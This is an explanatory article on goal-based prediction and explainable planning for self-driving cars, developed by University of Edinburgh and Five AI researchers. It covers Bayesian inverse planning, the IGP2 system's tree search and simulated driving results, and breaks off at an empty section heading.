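# Goal-based prediction and explainable planning for self-driving cars at the University of Edinburgh

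## The driving problem and the Edinburgh research on it

Goal-based prediction forecasts what a driver will do next by first working out where that driver is trying to go. From 2020 onwards, researchers at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, many of whom also worked at the British self-driving startup Five AI, built a series of systems on this idea. The systems estimate the probability that another car is heading for each of several places, and use those estimates to plan the self-driving car's own moves. The later systems also explain the plan to a passenger. The researchers mostly chose methods whose workings a person can read, while much of the field was moving towards large neural networks.

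### Why a car has to look several seconds ahead

A self-driving car controls only its own speed and steering. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between the car's goal of reaching a destination, which it can set aside once it arrives, and its goal of never colliding, which has to hold throughout. A car that waits at the give-way line forever meets the second goal but not the first. To meet both, it has to pull out, which commits it to the turn for several seconds. A car approaching at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in four seconds. Whether the turn is safe therefore depends on where that car will be by the end of it, which depends on what its driver does.

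A planner that cannot estimate where other drivers are heading has little choice but to wait for the road to clear. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020), the first paper in the Edinburgh series, measured the resulting delay in simulation. In one scene, the self-driving car has to join a priority road while one car slows to make a turn and another comes the opposite way. Over 100 versions with different starting positions and speeds, a planner that always waited for the priority lanes to empty took 12.89 seconds on average, while the paper's own system, IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning), took 7.24 seconds. In a scene where the car only had to change lanes, the two planners finished within a twentieth of a second of each other, so the delay comes from junctions. However, the always-wait planner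 is a deliberately simple baseline and hand-written rules drove the other cars, so the size of the gap on a real road is unknown.

Other groups have found the same pattern with different methods. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulated two cars meeting at a junction without signals. The most cautious controller crossed first in 2.6% of runs, while one that switched between caution and gently testing the other driver's reaction crossed first in 46.2%. Always crossing first would be dangerous, but the cautious car almost never got its turn.

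Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. In a complicated enough scene, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to milder failures, such as a self-driving car creeping across an intersection. Caution can also reinforce itself, as Soni and Fox (2026) describe in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Pedestrians who learn that a car always yields will claim priority every time, until the car makes no progress at all. Better prediction helps a good deal at a junction full of drivers with their own destinations, but it would not solve this pedestrian problem, because the car's prediction is already correct and it still has to yield.

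### One junction, and the words for it

Brewitt's blog post on IGP2 (2020) describes a self-driving car, called the *ego vehicle* in this literature, waiting to enter a junction and turn left. A second car has priority over it but has stopped, and a third car is coming towards the second. The second car could set off at any moment, but the reason it stopped suggests that it will wait. In left-hand traffic, its driver would have had no reason to stop before going straight on or turning left, but would have to let the oncoming car through before turning right. The driver is therefore probably turning right, and will stay put until the third car has passed and not cross the ego vehicle's path, so the ego vehicle can go now.

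A *goal* in this work is a state that a driver wants to reach, nearly always a place such as a junction exit. IGP2 also allows "stopping goals", a place plus a speed of zero, which cover a driver who has halted to let someone in. A car's *trajectory* is its position and speed at each moment. A *manoeuvre* is a basic driving act, and IGP2 has a short fixed list of them: follow the lane, change lane, turn, give way, stop. A *macro action* is a sequence of manoeuvres. "Exit right", for example, means following the lane to the turning, giving way and then turning right.

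The other terms come from probability. The *prior* is the probability of a goal before anyone has watched the car move. IGP2's experiments gave every goal the same prior, but priors can carry local knowledge. Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of traffic records showing that most cars turn into a nearby residential area in the evening. A flashing indicator could raise a prior too, though not to certainty, since drivers sometimes leave one on by accident. The *likelihood* measures how well a goal accounts for the trajectory so far. Stopping is a poor way of going straight on and an ordinary part of turning right, so in the junction scene the right turn has the higher likelihood. The *posterior* combines the two by Bayes' rule:

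posterior of a goal ∝ likelihood of the trajectory given that goal × prior of that goal

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products are rescaled to add up to one. As an invented example, suppose the stopped driver has three possible goals with priors of one third each, and the likelihoods are 0.1 for left, 0.1 for straight on and 0.6 for right. The posterior for the right turn is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 75%. If evening traffic raises the prior for the right turn to a half and lowers the other two to a quarter each, the same trajectory gives a posterior of about 86%.

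Computing these posteriors is called *goal recognition*. All the Edinburgh prediction systems use some version of this rule, and much of the difference between them is in how they obtain the likelihood.

### Interpretable, explainable, verifiable, faithful

These four words are easy to run together, and a system can have one of the properties while lacking another.

A system is interpretable if a person can follow how it got from input to output. GRIT, a goal recogniser, uses decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions about a car. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) print the tree for the goal "straight on" at one junction. For a car that is in the correct lane for going straight but angled to the left, the calculation starts at 0.5, multiplies by 1.97 for the lane and by 0.30 for the angle, and gives a likelihood of 0.291 (the printed weights are rounded). Anyone can redo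 the multiplication and see that the car's angle lowered the likelihood.

Explainability also depends on the listener, because the system has to give an answer that person can use. In AIhub's *Interview with Bálint Gyevnár* (2024), Gyevnár describes a self-driving car that changes lanes after another car cuts in front and slows down. Many existing tools would explain this to a passenger with importance scores, such as 5.2, −3.5 and 15.6 for features X, Y and Z. Gyevnár would have the car say that it changed lanes because the vehicle in front cut in and, if the passenger asks further, that this vehicle was presumably turning right and would have slowed them down. A system can have readable workings without being able to give such answers. IGP2's workings were readable from the start, but the explanations in the 2020 paper are sentences in a figure caption, and software that composes such sentences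 came two years later.

A verifiable system is simple enough that someone can prove a stated property of it for every possible input, not just the inputs tested. Brewitt and colleagues used an automatic solver to prove that, at one German T-junction, GRIT always ranks "turn left" as the most probable goal of a car in the left-turn lane. The solver disproved the matching claim about the straight-on lane by finding a counterexample in which a stationary car in that lane is angled to the left. Brewitt and colleagues call IGP2's predictions highly interpretable, but its planning involves too much computation for anyone to verify it.

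A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that changes lanes and cites a fallen tree as its reason. If that was the real reason, the car should carry straight on when the researchers edit the tree out of the picture. The researchers also compared versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write out their reasoning before they act, from before and after a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on 200 samples. The predicted paths often became more accurate even where the written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The sample is small, and the researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive rather than absent. But a passenger cannot tell from the words alone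 whether an explanation is faithful. *Cars that Explain*, an essay by Edinburgh's Autonomous Agents Research Group, describes faithfulness as a basic requirement for any explanation of an AI system.

### What the field was doing already

One established approach was to classify another car's current manoeuvre. A program observes the car's trajectory and labels it as, for example, a "lane change" or a "turn". The small set of labels keeps the problem manageable, but the forecast covers only the current manoeuvre. At Brewitt's junction, the program would correctly label the second car's manoeuvre "give way" or "stop", but the ego vehicle could not predict from that label what the car would do next.

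To represent this approach in their simulations, Albrecht and colleagues included a planner that assumed every other car would finish its current manoeuvre and then keep to its lane at constant speed. In the scene where IGP2 took 7.24 seconds and the always-wait planner took 12.89, this one took 9.80. It waited until the turning car had almost stopped. Brewitt explains that it then went ahead because it predicted that a stopped car would remain stopped for ever. Going ahead was the right decision in this scene, but the same prediction would be wrong if the other driver were about to move off.

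The other approach was to train deep neural networks on recordings of real traffic to learn which future paths tend to follow which past ones on a given road layout. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that these networks predict impressively well, but object that nobody can interpret how a network reaches its forecast and that it may do badly in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Albrecht and colleagues add that it is hard to obtain the forecasts in an interpretable form that a planner can use efficiently.

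When Brewitt and colleagues compared methods on recorded traffic in 2021, a fairly small recurrent network (one that processes a trajectory step by step) was the most accurate overall and the fastest. IGP2's goal recognition was less accurate and was the only method too slow to run in real time. The case for the Edinburgh approach therefore has to rest on people being able to read and check the predictor, and on the concern about how networks perform in unfamiliar conditions. The comparison could not settle that concern, because the researchers trained and tested on the same four road layouts.

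Some systems before IGP2 also started from goals. They planned a full path to each candidate goal, but a driver had to follow one of those paths quite closely before they could predict the goal with confidence. A compromise is to keep the opaque network and add a readable model to monitor it. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) review such monitors in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. For prediction and planning, most of them use decision trees to assess how risky the ego vehicle's actions are. It is difficult for a monitor to do this quickly without taking computing power from the system it monitors.

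### The people and the systems

Stefano Albrecht led the Autonomous Agents Research Group at Edinburgh and, according to Albrecht's former Edinburgh page, worked with the Five AI team on a Royal Society Industry Fellowship. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, also of the School of Informatics and Five AI, co-wrote the IGP2 paper and its 2021 extension, GOFI. Cillian Brewitt and Bálint Gyevnár (Balint Gyevnar on most of the papers) worked on IGP2 as Five AI interns. Brewitt was then first author of GRIT and its successor, OGRIT, while Gyevnar stayed on for a doctorate on explanation. Josiah Hanna, first author of the GOFI paper, listed affiliations with Five AI, Edinburgh and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

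Albrecht supervised Gyevnar's work on explanation with Christopher Lucas, a cognitive scientist interested in how people explain the world, and Shay Cohen, who works on natural language processing. The three supervisors and Cheng Wang, a postdoctoral researcher, ran a University of Edinburgh project based on IGP2 to let passengers question a car in ordinary language. After a first attempt in 2022, the collaboration produced two systems. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, and *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS.

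| First public | System | What it added | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | IGP2 | Goal recognition joined to the ego vehicle's own planning | ICRA 2021 |
| 2021 | GRIT | Goal recognition by decision trees that people can read and a solver can check | IROS 2021 |
| 2021 | GOFI | Inference about hidden vehicles along with goals | IROS 2021 |
| 2022 | First causal explanation method | Automatic explanations of IGP2's decisions in English | IJCAI workshop, 2022 |
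| 2022 | OGRIT | A version of GRIT for unfamiliar roads and blocked views | IROS 2023 |
| 2023 | CEMA | Causes found by simulating what would otherwise have happened | AAMAS 2024 |
| 2025 | AXIS | A language model that questions a driving simulator | AAMAS 2026 |

ICRA and IROS are robotics conferences, IJCAI covers AI in general, and AAMAS is the main meeting on systems of several interacting agents. As well as building systems, the researchers ran experiments with people. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain what a self-driving car does.

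Albrecht has since left Edinburgh and is now an associate professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where he leads the Autonomous Agents Research Group. The group now works mainly on deep reinforcement learning and on agents built from foundation models (large general-purpose neural networks). Driving is one of several industrial applications. Of the ten papers listed for 2026 on the group's *Publications* page, only the AXIS paper is about driving.

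It is unclear who is continuing the driving work at Edinburgh. The AXIS preprint of May 2025 still listed all four of its authors, including Lucas and Cohen, at Edinburgh, but Gyevnar's CV gives December 2025 as the end of the doctorate. Edinburgh's assistive-autonomy site includes the IGP2 paper among its publications. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy published together again in 2026, on robots that help people with disabilities.

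## Inferring a driver's goal from what would be rational

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for each goal. To obtain it, IGP2 plans a good path to each place the other driver might be heading and measures how much worse the driver's actual path has been. This method, called inverse planning, has roots in both psychology and automated planning.

### Origins in psychology and automated planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She might be taking an erratic route to a single destination, have changed her mind about where to go, or have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. People come up with such explanations effortlessly. Baker and colleagues propose that they do so by assuming that others act rationally, taking a roughly efficient route to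 their goals given what they believe about the world. Inverse planning takes a model of how a planner chooses actions to achieve a goal and uses it to infer the goal from the actions.

To test this, the researchers showed 16 people animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze with three marked destinations. They paused each animation partway and asked where the alien was heading. Each step carried a penalty proportional to its length, so the rational path was the shortest one. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had the same wall with a gap in it. An alien that went round the solid wall could have been going to destination A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the alien made the same movements, people rated B clearly less likely, because an alien going to B would have taken the shortcut. The inference about the stopped car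 at Brewitt's junction works the same way.

A version of the model in which each alien keeps one goal had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings, and letting the goal change partway raised this to 0.97. However, a simple rule that used only the alien's latest movement reached 0.96, so planning added little for most paths. Planning helped when the latest movement fitted two destinations and the earlier path favoured one of them. These correlations are good evidence that inverse planning resembles human judgement, but people may be wrong about where someone is going, so the correlations do not measure how well it would predict real drivers.

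Researchers in automated planning were working on the same problem. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) fixed a flaw in a method the pair had published the year before. The older method kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained every action observed so far, so a single wasted step could eliminate the true goal. In their example, an agent takes a slightly roundabout path across a grid to one of six destinations, and the older method rules out all six.

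The 2010 method ranks the goals instead. For each goal, it runs an ordinary planner twice, once to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs determines how well the goal accounts for the actions:

odds of the observed actions, given the goal = exp(−β × (cost with them − cost without them))

Here exp is the exponential function. The odds are 1 when the costs are equal and shrink quickly as the observed actions become more wasteful. The constant β sets how quickly they shrink. Six steps into the example, the observed path adds about 3.2 to the cost of reaching destination A and 0.8 to the cost of reaching C, so C is more probable.

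Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, from stacking lettered blocks to breaking into computer servers. With an optimal planner, the true goal was always among the top-ranked ones once half of the agent's actions were visible. But the agents' actions came from generated plans, which were optimal in four of the six kinds of problem, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work on people. The method was also slow. The optimal planner took roughly 20 to 35 minutes for each block-stacking problem, which had 20 possible goals.

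### Building a driver's plan from macro actions

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Planning and Interpretable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving*, the first draft of the IGP2 paper, applied the idea to traffic with two assumptions. Every vehicle is trying to reach one of a limited set of places, and it gets there by a plan made up of manoeuvres from a fixed library. Even an ordinary right turn takes three manoeuvres, so a search over single manoeuvres would have to look many steps ahead. IGP2 searches over macro actions instead:

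| Macro action | Condition for using it | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | None | Follow the lane as far as it is visible |
| Continue to next exit | On a roundabout, in any lane but the outer one | Follow the lane to the next exit point |
| Change left or right | There is a lane on that side | Follow the lane until the other lane is clear, then change |
| Exit left or right | The exit is ahead on the same lane | Follow the lane to the exit point, give way, turn |
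| Stop | There is a stopping goal ahead on the same lane | Follow the lane until close to it, stop |

A macro action also fills in details from the road layout, such as which lanes to watch when giving way. Each manoeuvre then sets a path along the road and a target speed, which is normally the speed limit but lower for bends and slower vehicles ahead. In a plan to turn across traffic, "give way" slows the car as it approaches the junction and adds a stop only if the lanes it has to cross are occupied.

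### From an observed path to a probability

IGP2 first lists the places the other car could be going. These are the end of its current road and the end of each connecting road it can reach, as far as the ego vehicle can see. IGP2 excludes places behind the other car. A goal here means only the next visible exit, not the driver's final destination.

IGP2 also needs an estimate of what the car is doing now, because a driver halfway through a lane change will normally finish it before doing anything else. A separate detector assigns a probability to each possible current manoeuvre, and IGP2 plans onwards from the point where that manoeuvre would end. Albrecht and colleagues left the detector's design to others and used a simulated one in their experiments. It gave the true manoeuvre a probability of 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the other manoeuvres. The manoeuvre it rated most likely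 was therefore always the true one, which no real detector could match.

For each goal, IGP2 then searches for two plans using A*, a standard method that repeatedly extends whichever partial plan looks best, here the one with the shortest driving time. The first plan starts where the ego vehicle first detected the car and ignores what the driver did afterwards. The second keeps the path the driver took and adds the best continuation from the car's current position.

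The plans that come out of this search have abrupt changes of speed where one manoeuvre meets the next, so IGP2 smooths them. It chooses the speeds v₁, v₂ and so on that minimise

Σ |vₜ − κ(xₜ)| + λ Σ |vₜ₊₁ − vₜ|

where κ(xₜ) is the target speed at the car's position xₜ. The first sum penalises departures from the target speeds and the second penalises changes from one moment to the next. The constant λ, which was 10 in the experiments, sets how much smoothness matters. The speeds may not go above their targets or change faster than the car can accelerate or brake, and full stops stay as they are. IGP2 does not smooth the part of the path that the driver has already covered, because the unevenness there may be the evidence. If it evened out a driver's early braking, it would lose the sign that they were about to turn.

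Each complete trajectory then gets a reward. This is a weighted sum of scores for driving time, jerk (how suddenly the acceleration changes), the curvature of the path and the distance to the vehicle in front. The likelihood of the observed trajectory s, given a goal g, is

L(s | g) = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

The symbol r̂ stands for the reward of the best plan from the first sighting, and r̄ for the reward of the observed path plus its best continuation. The driver can at most match the best plan, so r̄ − r̂ is normally zero or negative. The likelihood is 1 when the difference is zero and approaches 0 as the shortfall grows. (The first draft has a minus sign in front of β, evidently by mistake, since that would make a goal more probable the worse the driver's path suited it.) By Bayes' rule, multiplying each likelihood by the goal's prior and rescaling gives the posteriors.

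As an invented example, suppose a car has changed lanes towards an exit and started to slow down. If its goal is "exit", its path is nearly as good as the best plan, with a reward difference of −0.2. If its goal is "straight on", the lane change and braking were unnecessary, and the difference is −2.0. With β = 1, the likelihoods are exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and exp(−2.0) = 0.14. If the priors are equal, the posteriors are about 0.86 for the exit and 0.14 for straight on.

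With β = 0.1, the same driving gives about 0.55 and 0.45, and with β = 5 the exit is almost certain. β sets how strictly the system expects drivers to behave rationally. If it is too low, clear evidence barely changes the probabilities, and if it is too high, a small lapse can all but rule out the true goal. Albrecht and colleagues set it to 1, but that value can only be interpreted alongside the reward weights, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. The best value also depends on how much the model leaves out. In the maze experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people's judgments best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model needed a lower β because it had to treat every change of mind as noise in the alien's behavior.

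IGP2's comparison differs slightly from Ramírez and Geffner's. They compare the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, whereas IGP2 compares it with the best plan overall. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the difference with an agent that can move only up, down or sideways and whose first step is up. One possible goal is directly above the agent, and two others are above it but off to the sides. The step lies on a shortest path to all three, so IGP2's formula would give them equal likelihoods. Ramírez and Geffner's formula favours the goal directly above, because every shortest path to it starts with that step, while an agent heading for either of the others could have gone sideways first. Similarly, if a driver stays in a lane that is required for turning left but also allows going straight on, IGP2 would miss some of the evidence for a left turn.

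### Several trajectories for each goal, and gaps in the record

A planner also needs to know how a driver will get to a goal. A driver who is taking the next exit might change lanes now or wait until after the next car. IGP2 therefore lets A* find more than one plan per goal, up to two in the experiments, and weights the resulting trajectories by their rewards:

probability of a trajectory, given the goal ∝ exp(γ × its reward)

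The constant γ plays the same role here as β in the likelihood. If two trajectories to the exit have rewards of −1.0 and −1.5 and γ is 1, their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. Multiplying these by the exit's probability of 0.86 from the earlier example gives 0.53 and 0.33 for the two ways of exiting, and the probability of going straight on remains 0.14.

Both plans come from hand-written rules about speed. *Flash* (Antonello, Dobre and colleagues, 2022), a later system from Five AI and Edinburgh, kept the Bayesian inverse planning but used a set of small neural networks to predict each car's speed over time. On NGSIM, a widely used set of highway recordings, its trajectory errors were as low as those of the best existing methods. Highways have few exits to choose between, so this result is better evidence for the speed forecasts than for the goal recognition.

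The ego vehicle can also lose sight of a car for a few seconds. IGP2 then runs A* from the car's last position before the gap to its first position after it, and treats the result as the path the driver took. Albrecht and colleagues tested this by deleting an entire lane change from the record in two of their scenes. IGP2 still recognised the right goal, with a slightly lower probability. This gap was fairly easy to fill, because a car that disappears in one lane and reappears in another must have changed lanes in between. A gap that hid a hesitation or a brief stop would be harder, since A* would fill it with efficient driving and remove that evidence.

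### Drivers who do not fit the assumption

*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) points out that methods for recognising goals from plan costs all depend on the agent being roughly rational. The formula does allow for imperfect driving. A driver who wanders a little in the lane loses some reward under every goal, and if the losses are similar, they cancel out when IGP2 rescales the posteriors.

A driver's error misleads goal recognition more when it resembles a sensible step towards another goal. A nervous driver who slows down at every junction will look as if they are about to turn at each one. The exponential formula cannot represent such a habit, because it treats errors as random and less likely the more they reduce the driver's reward. *GRAIL* (2026) makes the same criticism of goal recognition in general, and its method learns from examples of how agents behave. It recognised goals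 substantially better than earlier methods in a grid world and a simulated reaching task, though neither involves driving. A less drastic remedy is to keep assuming that drivers are rational but learn from recordings what they are trying to optimise. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes versions of this that adapt to each person's driving style. If the nervous driver's reward put comfort well above speed, slowing down would be weaker evidence of a turn.

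Albrecht and colleagues also tested a more dangerous kind of error by changing two of their scenes so that a car slowed down as if to leave a roundabout or let the ego vehicle in, then suddenly accelerated straight ahead. A version of IGP2 that planned only for the most probable goal and trajectory had a collision rate of 2–3%, and each time the other car ran into the ego vehicle. The full system had no collisions. Both versions recognise goals in the same way, so the full system avoided collisions because its planner also allows for less probable goals.

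The formula can assign a high probability to a wrong goal, with no sign that the driver's real goal is missing from the list. Suppose that a driver is looking for a driveway that IGP2 does not know about, and that the reward differences are −5.2 for "exit" and −7.0 for "straight on". Both goals explain the driving poorly, with likelihoods of 0.006 and 0.001. But the gap between the reward differences is the same as in the earlier example, so after rescaling the posteriors are again 0.86 and 0.14. A system could detect such cases by checking whether all the raw likelihoods are low. Brewitt's blog post lists this kind of anomaly detection as future work.

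*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes short lists of goals as typical of Bayesian methods. Its own system, for robots that learn from demonstrations, writes each candidate intention as a small computer program, so it does not need a list. For a car, this approach would probably require a much larger search, and IGP2 was already too slow to run in real time with a handful of goals.

Drivers can also change their minds, but IGP2, like the fixed-goal model from the maze experiment, evaluates the whole path since the first sighting against a single goal. When an alien went round the wall and then turned towards B, people switched their answer to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Similarly, if a driver moves into an exit lane and then moves back, IGP2 keeps counting the detour as evidence against "straight on". The effect is limited because IGP2 drops the exit from its list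 of possible goals once the car has passed it. Until then, the ego vehicle may plan around a turn that the driver has already abandoned. The changing-goal model avoids this by allowing some probability of a switch after every action, so older evidence gradually loses weight.

Albrecht and colleagues let IGP2 add one goal to the list during driving. In their merging scene, the ego vehicle needs to join a queue of traffic, and an approaching driver stops to leave a space for it. Stopping there is not a rational way to reach any of the junction exits, so IGP2 adds a stopping goal at the other car's current position when that car's speed reaches zero. According to Brewitt, IGP2 at first gives a higher probability to a right turn, for which the driver would have to give way to oncoming traffic. The longer the car stands still, the more probable the stopping goal becomes, until the ego vehicle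 pulls into the space.

This works in the scene the researchers designed, but a stopping goal will fit almost any stationary car, since the driver has already achieved it. The driver could be letting someone in, unloading a parcel or sitting in a car that has broken down. Baker and colleagues discuss the general problem that a sufficiently elaborate goal can explain any behaviour. To compensate, their model gives more elaborate goals a lower prior, whereas the IGP2 experiments used the same prior for all goals. The reason for the stop also matters because a driver who has finished unloading may set off just as the ego vehicle pulls in. A driver may also have stopped for something the ego vehicle cannot see, which is the problem GOFI addresses.

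### When the planner finds no route to the true goal

All these cases depend on IGP2 finding a plan to the place where the driver is going. When Brewitt and colleagues ran its goal recognition on recordings of real traffic, it found no plan to the true goal in 1.3% of samples at a T-junction, 7.0% at an unmarked crossroads, 10.1% at a marked crossroads with separate lanes for exiting and 1.0% at a roundabout. A route existed in every one of these samples, because the researchers took the true goal from where the car actually went. The most likely explanation is that real drivers sometimes do things that the fixed library of macro actions cannot reproduce.

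IGP2 gives a goal a probability of zero if it finds no plan to it. This is much worse than a low probability because changing β or the prior cannot raise it, and a planner that relies on these probabilities will not prepare for that goal at all. Giving every goal on the list a small minimum probability would prevent this. Developers can easily investigate a bad prediction with the viewer described on the IGP2 documentation's *Goal Recognition* page. Clicking on a car draws both plans for every goal, one in cyan and one in green.

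Brewitt and colleagues partly attribute IGP2's lower accuracy than GRIT and the recurrent network to these failures. They also suggest that IGP2's priors were too coarse. IGP2 had one prior for each exit, whereas GRIT had separate priors for reaching the same exit by turning left or going straight on.

The settings for this test also differed from those in the original simulations. At the three junctions, the reward depended only on the car's heading, not on driving time. At the roundabout, heading had a thousand times the weight of driving time. The researchers also left out the "stop" macro action. With those settings, a driver who waits at a junction loses no reward for waiting, so the recordings did not really test the inference that a stopped car must be about to turn across traffic. The evidence for that inference comes from simulations in which the other cars followed hand-written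 rules and used the same manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them.

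## Planning the car's own manoeuvres under uncertainty about others' goals

Goal recognition gives the ego vehicle several possible futures for each car around it. If three cars each have three possible goals and two ways of reaching each goal, there are 216 combinations, and the ego vehicle has to choose a plan while it is still uncertain which combination will occur. IGP2 uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate a few dozen of these combinations, try different moves for the ego vehicle in them, and choose the move with the best estimated score.

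### How the search works

Brewitt's blog post explains that IGP2 starts each simulation by randomly drawing a current manoeuvre, a goal and a trajectory for every other car, using the probabilities it has inferred. It then assumes these are correct until the simulation ends, which Hanna and colleagues call determinisation. A car with an 86% chance of leaving at an exit takes that exit in about 26 of 30 simulations.

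IGP2 next picks a macro action for the ego vehicle and simulates it to the end while the other cars follow their trajectories. If the ego vehicle has not reached its goal, IGP2 picks another macro action and simulates that too. Over many simulations this produces a tree. Each branch is a macro action, and each node is a point where one macro action ends and the next begins.

The search has to divide its effort between macro actions that have scored well and ones it has barely tried. The released IGP2 code includes a standard rule for this called UCB1, which picks the macro action with the highest value of

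Q + c √(ln N / n)

Q is the macro action's estimated score so far, N is the number of times the search has visited the node, and n is the number of times it has tried this macro action there. The constant c is √2 by default. The second term is large for macro actions with few tries, so the search returns to them from time to time.

A simulation ends when the ego vehicle reaches its goal, collides, or has used five macro actions without arriving. If it arrives, its score is the reward of its trajectory, which covers things like driving time and jerk. Albrecht and colleagues set the score to −1 for a collision and also for running out of macro actions. IGP2 then passes the score r back up the tree. For the last macro action in the simulation, the update is

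Q ← Q + (r − Q) / n

which makes Q the average of the scores so far. For each earlier macro action, IGP2 puts the highest Q at the following node in place of r, on the assumption that the ego vehicle will choose its best continuation. After 30 simulations, the ego vehicle starts on the macro action with the highest Q at the top of the tree. The whole search runs again every second with updated goal probabilities.

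In an invented example, a car has cut in ahead of the ego vehicle and may be about to slow down for an exit. Staying behind it scores −0.6 if the other car exits and −0.3 if it drives on, while changing lanes scores −0.4 either way. With an 86% probability of the exit, staying has an expected score of about −0.56, so the ego vehicle changes lanes. It would do so at any probability above one third, even if the exit were not the most likely explanation.

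The same arithmetic applies to collisions, which score −1. If changing lanes scores −0.3 when it succeeds and staying put scores −0.5, the search will choose to change lanes even with a 28% chance of a crash. Any finite penalty makes some risk acceptable, and −1 is a mild penalty unless ordinary driving scores are very close to zero. A crash also gets the same score as a plan that is unfinished after five macro actions.

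The search tree in the released code also cannot represent a plan like "move up to the line, then decide once it is clear where the other car is going". The code identifies each node only by the ego vehicle's own macro actions, so simulations in which the other car exits share nodes with simulations in which it drives on. Replanning every second partly makes up for this, as does the "give way" manoeuvre, which checks the traffic itself.

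### Driving times in four scenes and two towns

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated scenes. In the lane-change scene, a car cuts in and slows down for a turning. In the junction scene, a stopped car is waiting to turn across traffic. In the roundabout scene, the ego vehicle needs to enter while another car is going round. In the merging scene, a driver in a queue stops to leave a space for the ego vehicle. Each scene had 100 instances, with starting positions shifted by up to 10 metres and initial speeds between 5 and 10 metres per second. The table gives the average driving time in seconds.

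| Planner | Lane change | Junction | Roundabout | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, likeliest goal and trajectory only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Constant speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Constant speed, averaged over 2 seconds | 6.01 | 11.31 | 10.49 | 13.59 |
| Always wait | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

The standard errors are 0.17 seconds or less, so the random starts don't explain the large gaps. In the lane-change scene, every planner changed lanes in time to avoid being held up. IGP2 did so earlier than the constant-speed and always-wait planners, but gained almost nothing by it.

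All five planners use the same tree search. The constant-speed planner differs from IGP2 only in lacking goal recognition. The always-wait planner also lacks it and has a stricter "give way" manoeuvre. At the junction, IGP2 was 5.65 seconds faster than the always-wait planner. Dropping the stricter manoeuvre accounts for 3.09 seconds of that, and goal recognition for the other 2.56. At the roundabout, goal recognition accounts for nearly all of the gain, because the constant-speed planner also had to wait for the other car to leave.

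Averaging the speed over two seconds made things worse at the junction, probably because a car that has just stopped still has a positive average speed. The always-wait planner did worst in the merging scene. It ignored the space the other driver had left and could go only after that driver had given up and closed the gap.

The researchers also generated two random towns, each covering 0.16 square kilometres, and gave the ego vehicle ten routes in each. The vehicle could see for 50 metres and always had eight other cars in the area. IGP2 and the always-wait planner completed all 20 routes, and IGP2 was faster on almost every one. The towns are a better test of variety than the four scenes. However, the full constant-speed planner was not tested in them, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from goal recognition rather than from dropping the strict waiting rule.

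A third planner tested in the towns combined constant-speed predictions with a search only one macro action deep. It completed no routes because it often took a wrong turn. This is good evidence for planning several macro actions ahead, but it has little to do with predicting other drivers.

### Planning for every goal or only the likeliest

The version of IGP2 that planned only for each car's most likely goal and trajectory was 0.18 seconds faster than the full system at the roundabout and 0.43 seconds faster in the merging scene. The full system was sometimes more cautious because a few of its simulations included a less convenient goal.

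That caution helped in the modified scenes where the other driver suddenly accelerated. Only the version that planned for a single guess at the driver's goal had collisions there. That version ignores a goal with a 40% probability if another goal is more likely, however bad the consequences could be. Hanna and colleagues later found the same weakness in scenes with hidden vehicles.

The difference in collisions is plausible but rests on few crashes. If the modified scenes also had 100 instances each, the single-guess version's rate of 2–3% means two or three crashes per scene. No crashes in 100 runs of the full system would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

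Thirty simulations are also a coarse approximation to the full set of beliefs. A goal with a probability of 5% will be missing from all 30 about one time in five, and a goal with a probability of 1% about three times in four. The search also divides the simulations among the ego vehicle's options. If three macro actions get ten simulations each, any one of them has a 60% chance of never being tested against the 5% goal. IGP2 plans again a second later and may sample the goal then, but by that time the ego vehicle may have pulled out. More simulations would help but would take more computing time.

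### One decision at the roundabout

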